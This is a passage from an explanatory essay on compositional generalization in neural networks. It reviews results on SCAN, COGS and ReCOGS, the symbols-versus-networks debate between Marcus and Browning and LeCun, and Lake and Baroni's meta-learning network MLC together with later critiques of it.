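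Kim and Linzen had considered whether the numbering caused the failures on deep nesting. They thought it hadn't, because only 0.5% of the wrong answers were correct apart from the numbers. But in 90% of the errors the network stopped too early, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation that length was the obstacle.

Wu and colleagues' revised benchmark, ReCOGS, numbers the words at random and accepts any answer with the right meaning. The LSTM still scored only 13.4% on modified subjects and the transformer 4.5%, so the notation explains the zeros but not the whole difficulty. Bruns (2025), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*, wrote a solution by hand in a programming language whose programs correspond to transformers. On a version of ReCOGS that keeps the original numbering, it scored 92% on modified subjects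 and 100% on every other generalization case. Transformers can therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training does not produce it.

Patel's and Wu's teams could make these discoveries because they controlled the data. They could change one feature, hold the rest fixed and see what happened to the score.

### Disagreement between benchmarks

If several benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank models in mostly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, tested this by running six models on 18 splits of four datasets. The models were two pretrained transformers (T5 and BART), three networks trained from scratch, and one designed for compositional tasks. Two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, are artificial. The other two, GeoQuery and Spider, concern databases and use questions written by people.

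For each of the 153 pairs of splits, they calculated how similarly the two splits ranked the models, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), with 0 meaning no relation. The average was 0.22, and only 10 pairs reached 0.7, the threshold for high agreement. Repeating the same split with different random starting points gave 0.76, so chance variation accounts for only part of the disagreement.

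T5 and BART scored similarly on COGS, at 83% and 79%, but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 scored 95% and BART scored 0.4%.

Sun and colleagues' data give little support to the defense that benchmarks disagree because they test different compositional abilities, such as handling longer sentences and handling new words. When they compared only the splits that test longer sequences, one from each dataset, average agreement was 0.16. Different splits of the same dataset agreed more closely (0.38) than the same kind of split on different datasets (0.32).

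Model rankings agreed much more across the datasets written by people (0.54) than across the artificial ones (0.22). This supports the critics, but GeoQuery and Spider also share a task, which may explain some of the agreement. The rankings also cover only six models. Even so, a claim that one model is "more compositional" than another needs support from more than one benchmark.

### The irregularity of natural language

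English speakers can say "Emma gave the book to the museum" or "Emma gave the museum the book". They can also say "Emma donated the book to the museum", but "Emma donated the museum the book" sounds wrong. A learner of English therefore has to learn which verbs a pattern excludes as well as how to extend it to new ones. Kim and Linzen discuss "donate", but they included only verbs to which the patterns apply in COGS. A model that extended every pattern to every verb could get full marks on the benchmark without having learned these exceptions.

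Wu and colleagues raise a related doubt about modified subjects. Because many languages treat subjects and objects differently, a learner who has seen thousands of modified objects but no modified subjects might reasonably infer that the language doesn't allow them. The expected answer is then only one of the generalizations that the training data support.

Kim and Linzen reply that writing the grammar gives them full control over what the learner sees and guarantees examples of constructions that are rare in ordinary text. They know, for example, that "hedgehog" was never an object in training, which would be hard to establish for text from the web. They also estimate that their sentence types cover 70–80% of the sentences that occur naturally in English.

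### Language models and exposure in pretraining

Pretraining exposes a model to the word "hedgehog" in every grammatical position before the model is trained on COGS. Sun and colleagues measured the effect of this exposure by replacing words in SCAN and GeoQuery with invented strings of letters, as Kim, Linzen and Paul Smolensky had done for COGS. Scores fell sharply for pretrained models but not for networks trained from scratch. Some of the drop may come from the strangeness of the strings, but it still suggests that the original scores overstated how well pretrained models generalize from the training set.

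Exposure mainly weakens the evidence from correct answers, which may now be partly due to pretraining. A wrong answer is still a failure to combine parts that the model has seen.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues prompted an OpenAI model to break each SCAN command into shorter ones, solve those in order and build the full answer from the results. With 14 worked examples in the prompt and no further training, the model scored at least 99% on every split, including length. It scored about 16% when prompted to reason step by step without this breakdown. The researchers supplied the method for breaking down commands, so the result shows that the model could follow a compositional procedure, but not that it would discover one.

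Further training on SCAN works much less well. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first by having them imitate correct answers and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded whole answers.

| Test | Imitation only | Best with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% and 18.4% | 23.4% and 22.7% |
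| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% and 78.1% | 71.5% and 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% and 82.1% | 83.9% and 83.2% |
| CFQ, hardest splits | 81.1% and 78.7% | 83.9% and 80.8% |

*In each cell, Llama comes first and Qwen second.*

The two models' CFQ scores are about twice those of the largest T5 model in 2020. On SCAN's length split, however, they barely improve on the recurrent networks of 2017, and on the "turn left" split they do worse than the best of those networks. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so their scores do not show what the strongest systems can do.

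*COGITAO* (2025) tested stronger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on a different task, applying sequences of transformations to shapes on a grid. The models did reasonably well on familiar kinds of sequence, but their accuracy dropped steeply on new combinations. They did significantly better when the prompt gave a transformation a plain name, such as "rotate90", than when it used an arbitrary code, such as "t1", whose meaning they had to work out from examples. As with the invented words, some of the models' success depended on the names' usual meanings.

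## Did Lake's results favour symbols or neural networks?

Both sides of the argument over symbols in AI have used Lake's work. Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, cited Omniglot and SCAN when he argued that neural networks need explicit symbols. Lake and Baroni later presented MLC as evidence that a standard network can become systematic through practice, without explicit symbols.

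### What Marcus took from Omniglot and SCAN

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten weaknesses of the neural networks of the time, starting with their need for large amounts of data. People told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately work out whether they have one. Marcus attributed this to an ability to represent relationships between variables, as algebra does. He cited the Omniglot paper, among others, to support his point that people learn complex rules far more efficiently than networks do.

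Omniglot supports the point about efficiency better than the explanation, because recognizing a character from one drawing doesn't obviously require algebra.

Marcus used SCAN to support another of his ten points, that networks have no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause. He had conjectured in 2001 that recurrent networks would have trouble extending this kind of structure to unfamiliar sentences. He presented Lake and Baroni's results as a test of that kind of conjecture, but SCAN is an odd test of it because its grammar has no recursion and "jump twice" has very little hierarchy.

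Marcus drew a closer parallel in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), with an experiment he had published in 1998. He trained a simple network to output whatever binary number it received, using only even numbers. Because these all end in 0, the network typically answered 1110 when he gave it 1111. The networks tested on SCAN had likewise failed to extend a general pattern to "jump". Marcus had already said in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) that Lake and Baroni's work showed his early experiments still held.

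To solve this problem, Marcus proposed giving AI systems operations over variables. A programmer who writes f(*x*) = *x* doesn't need to show the computer any odd numbers, because the operation applies to whatever value *x* takes. He called such operations the only known solution, but a partial one, since they don't explain how a system learns. He therefore wanted hybrids of symbols and neural networks, and pointed to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which combines a search through possible moves with networks that evaluate positions.

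The SCAN results don't support as strong a conclusion. Lake and Baroni did not compare their recurrent networks with a hybrid neural-symbolic model, and Patel and colleagues later got standard networks to pass the "jump" test just by adding verbs to the training data.

### The case for learning symbols

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Marcus in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They agreed with him that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but disputed that engineers have to build the ability in. They argued that words and numerals are mostly cultural inventions that people learn to use, and that a network could learn to use them too by training on examples of correct reasoning.

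Browning and LeCun also had a practical objection to hybrids. Networks learn through many small adjustments, and a hand-built module that manipulates discrete symbols can't be adjusted this way. They expected such a module to become a bottleneck, although they did not want people to stop studying hybrids.

Browning and LeCun admitted that the networks of the time handled symbols unreliably. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle. Marcus thought such mistakes showed that a mechanism was missing, while Browning and LeCun thought further training might remove them. More examples of failure couldn't settle the matter, because both sides expected failures. A network that became systematic through training alone would be much better evidence.

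### One MLC episode

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, set out to produce such a network. Their method, MLC, trains a network on a long series of small invented languages. A simplified episode might contain these study examples:

- dax → RED
- fep → BLUE
- kiki → GREEN
- dax blicket → RED RED RED
- fep blicket → BLUE BLUE BLUE

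The query is "kiki blicket". A learner who has worked out that "blicket" means "three times" will answer GREEN GREEN GREEN, even though "kiki" has appeared only on its own, as "jump" does in SCAN.

The network is a standard transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models. It receives the query and all the study examples as one string and outputs a row of colors. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the intended answer and adjusts the weights. In the next episode "blicket" may be a color and "kiki" a rule for reversing the order, so memorizing what the words mean doesn't help. The network has to get better at working out meanings from examples and combining them.

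Lake and Baroni trained a network on 100,000 episodes, each with four color words and three words for rules. They then froze its weights, so it had to learn each new language from the examples in its input.

### People and networks on the same test

This time, Lake and Baroni did test people. Participants had to learn a language with three rules, which amount to the following in English:

- "red thrice" → RED RED RED
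- "red surround blue" → RED BLUE RED
- "red after blue" → BLUE RED

The rules can be combined, so "green surround red after blue" gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. Participants saw nonsense words instead of these English ones, learned the rules in stages from 14 examples, and then answered 10 new queries with the examples still on the screen. Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who failed attention checks. They kept this set of rules out of the network's training.

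| Learner | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| MLC, average of 10 runs | 92.9% |
| MLC, best run | 100% |
| The same transformer without meta-learning | 0% |
| GPT-4, examples sorted from short to long | 58.0% |
| GPT-4, examples in random order | 14.0% |

The transformer without meta-learning learned from the 14 examples alone. It got nothing right in any of its 10 runs, even though Lake and Baroni stopped its training at the point most favourable to its test score. It had the same design as MLC, so the difference in their results came from meta-learning.

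In the paper's supplement, Lake and Baroni called GPT-4's performance fragile because it depended heavily on the order of the examples. GPT-4 was the strongest language model available to them in 2023, and its scores don't indicate what later models can do.

Lake and Baroni also wanted the network to make the same mistakes as people. About a quarter of people's errors came from treating every word as a color, so that "red thrice" became red followed by some other color. People also tended to keep the colors in the order of the words when a rule required the reverse. MLC made similar mistakes, which is unsurprising because Lake and Baroni trained it on them. They gave it the correct answer to about 80% of training queries and a human-like mistake for the rest, to match the accuracy they had measured in people.

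In a second experiment, Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess what seven invented phrases might mean, without seeing any examples. They then scored each model by the probability it gave to people's answers. The scores are logarithms, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Model | Main test | Guessing without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic model: correct rules plus random slips | −538.8 | – |
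| Symbolic model with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC trained only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC trained for both tasks at once | −349.2 | −635.7 |

On the main test, the symbolic model with human biases did as well as ordinary MLC. Lake and Baroni found this unsurprising because both models had the same rules and the same typical mistakes. MLC did far better on the guessing task, but it had trained on other participants' guesses, while the symbolic model had only three fixed biases. The comparison shows that a network can fit human behavior more flexibly than a hand-written model, but it is weaker evidence about whether people's minds use symbols.

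### MLC on SCAN and COGS

For the older benchmarks, Lake and Baroni made episodes by shuffling the meanings of words in the existing training data. For example, "jump" might mean WALK in one SCAN episode and LOOK in the next. At test time the words had their normal meanings, and the study examples for the "jump" split always included "jump" by itself.

| Test | Errors without meta-learning | Errors with MLC |
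|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 6.08% | 0.87% |
| SCAN, length | – | 100% |
| COGS, 3 structural cases | – | 100% |

The improvement on "jump" is very large, but Lake and Baroni gave the network a hint by shuffling "jump" with words such as "walk" and "run", which indicated that these words play similar roles. Much of the original difficulty was that the networks had not learned this on their own. For COGS, Lake and Baroni also supplied the word classes, including a list of 406 common nouns, but not which word corresponded to which symbol in the answer.

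MLC got nothing right on the length split or on new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni argue that these tests mostly require *productivity*, the ability to handle ever longer and more complex expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn had treated productivity separately from systematicity. The distinction is fair, but speakers of a language need both.

They acknowledged that the failure occurred because MLC can handle new queries only in episodes that resemble its training episodes. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Lake's co-author on Omniglot, made the same point in Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*. In the same article, Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who has long studied how networks might represent symbols, said that the work "breaks important ground". In Live Science's *In a 1st, AI neural network captures 'critical aspect of human intelligence'*, however,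 he said that it moves toward compositional generalization but "doesn't nail it".

### Queries that the network gets wrong

Later critics asked how well MLC does even on familiar kinds of episode. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) examined the 200 validation episodes that Lake and Baroni had used to check their networks. The exact grammars were new, but when Woydt and colleagues ignored which word stood for which color or rule, they found that 179 of the 200 episodes used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. A network could have memorized these combinations and needed only to work out what each word meant.

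This makes the validation scores, which averaged about 95%, less convincing. It doesn't affect the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni excluded that test's set of rules from training, however the words and colors were relabelled.

Woydt and colleagues also found episodes on which the network did badly. In the worst one, it was right 41% of the time and often confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but several other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear. The researchers seem to have tested the version of MLC that Lake and Baroni had trained to imitate human errors, so some wrong answers were to be expected. But neither of the two kinds of error in its training would produce three circles instead of two.

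In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) avoided this problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They kept the study examples from the human experiment and changed the query. Of 100 randomly generated queries, the network answered 51 correctly however the words and colors were assigned, 24 under only some assignments, and 25 under none.

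One closely examined query has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the color that the examples show only by itself. The correct answer is BLUE BLUE BLUE RED BLUE RED. The network gave this answer 46% of the time, and its accuracy rises to 70% if a different grouping of the words is also accepted. Yet it could answer "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which has the same structure. Its accuracy also depended on which color the examples showed only by itself, ranging from 62% for green to 16% for yellow, although the colors are interchangeable under the rules.

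Lake suggested in private correspondence that Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffle the study examples, in case the failure came from one particular order. Shuffling raised accuracy on this query from 46% to 64%. They saw this dependence on order as a further sign of fragility, the same objection Lake and Baroni had made to GPT-4.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with rules that repeat a color some other number of times. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn to repeat a color nine times, or even once. It failed outside this range even when it only had to copy the answer from the study examples. When they retrained the network without rules that produce four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training had included three and five.

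Lake and Baroni had reported a more encouraging result on new rules. MLC learned to apply 26 rules that had never occurred in training, with over 99% accuracy. But all 26 produced eight circles, a length the network had practiced. It could learn a complicated new rule when the output had a familiar length, but it could not learn the trivial rule "repeat once".

Lake and Baroni's own account of MLC's limits would predict the failure on nine repetitions. The 25 queries that were never answered correctly are stronger evidence against their claim, because they used the same rules and study examples as the ten-query test on which the best network had scored 100%. Ten queries were too few to show that the network was "perfectly systematic", as Lake and Baroni had called it.

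However, nobody has shown that people would do better on these queries. Lake and Baroni's participants answered only the original ten, and got about a fifth of their answers wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not show the same pattern of failures, and it is hard to imagine someone who can learn to repeat a color three times or five times but not four. Goodale and Mascarenhas's results show that MLC is not fully systematic, but we can only guess how far it falls short of people until someone tests people on the same queries.

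### Behaving systematically and explaining systematicity

Goodale and Mascarenhas's second objection would apply even if MLC had answered every query correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why everyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and they never denied that a network could *behave* systematically.

Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind could store these as a list and use them correctly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four, since a list of three would be just as easy to store. If speakers instead build sentences from a, b and R, anyone who can form aRb has what they need to form bRa. A designer could still forbid bRa, but only by adding a special rule.

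The design of MLC's transformer doesn't explain systematicity in this way. The same design scored zero without meta-learning, so it doesn't guarantee systematicity, and any explanation has to come from the training.

Children are not born able to combine words as adults do, and they get better at learning words as they grow. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may become systematic by constantly practicing using new words in combination. Everyone who learns a language gets this practice, which could explain why everyone develops the ability. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* gives some support to meta-learning as a model of people. Its meta-trained network could combine rules in new ways, and like people it learned better when similar trials came in blocks than when they were mixed.

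This hypothesis is reasonable, and Goodale and Mascarenhas are too quick to deny that a history of learning can be an explanation. But Lake and Baroni concede that children do not develop by practicing on thousands of related grammars, and a network that still fails on a quarter of new queries after such practice does not have the ability that needs explaining. Lake and Baroni's claim to have "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was therefore premature.

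Woydt and colleagues conclude that networks need symbolic representations and a way to check and correct the rules they infer. They favor hybrids but also want training that leads networks to develop symbols on their own. Some evidence suggests that this already happens. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for symbols inside ordinary networks, including seven large language models. Their coauthors included Smolensky and Tal Linzen, who helped create COGS.

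They used a scheme that Smolensky proposed in 1990, which represents a sentence as a set of words, each paired with a position. "Cats chase dogs" contains "cats" as subject, "chase" as verb and "dogs" as object. Each word and each position has its own list of numbers. For each pair, the scheme multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the position's list, which gives a table of products. It then adds together the tables for all the pairs. This distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", whereas adding up only the words' lists would give both sentences the same total.

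McCoy and colleagues fitted such a formula to each network's internal representations, then replaced those representations with the formula's output. The networks behaved almost as before. The researchers could also move "clever" to the object's position in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as though its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A formula fitted only to sentences without "scientist" as the subject still worked when "scientist" was the subject, which suggests that the network combined words and positions in a regular way.

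Fodor and Pylyshyn could call this an implementation of symbols, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure is important for intelligent behavior. But nobody had designed these networks to contain that structure. This supports both Marcus's view that intelligent systems need symbols and Browning and LeCun's view that networks can learn them.
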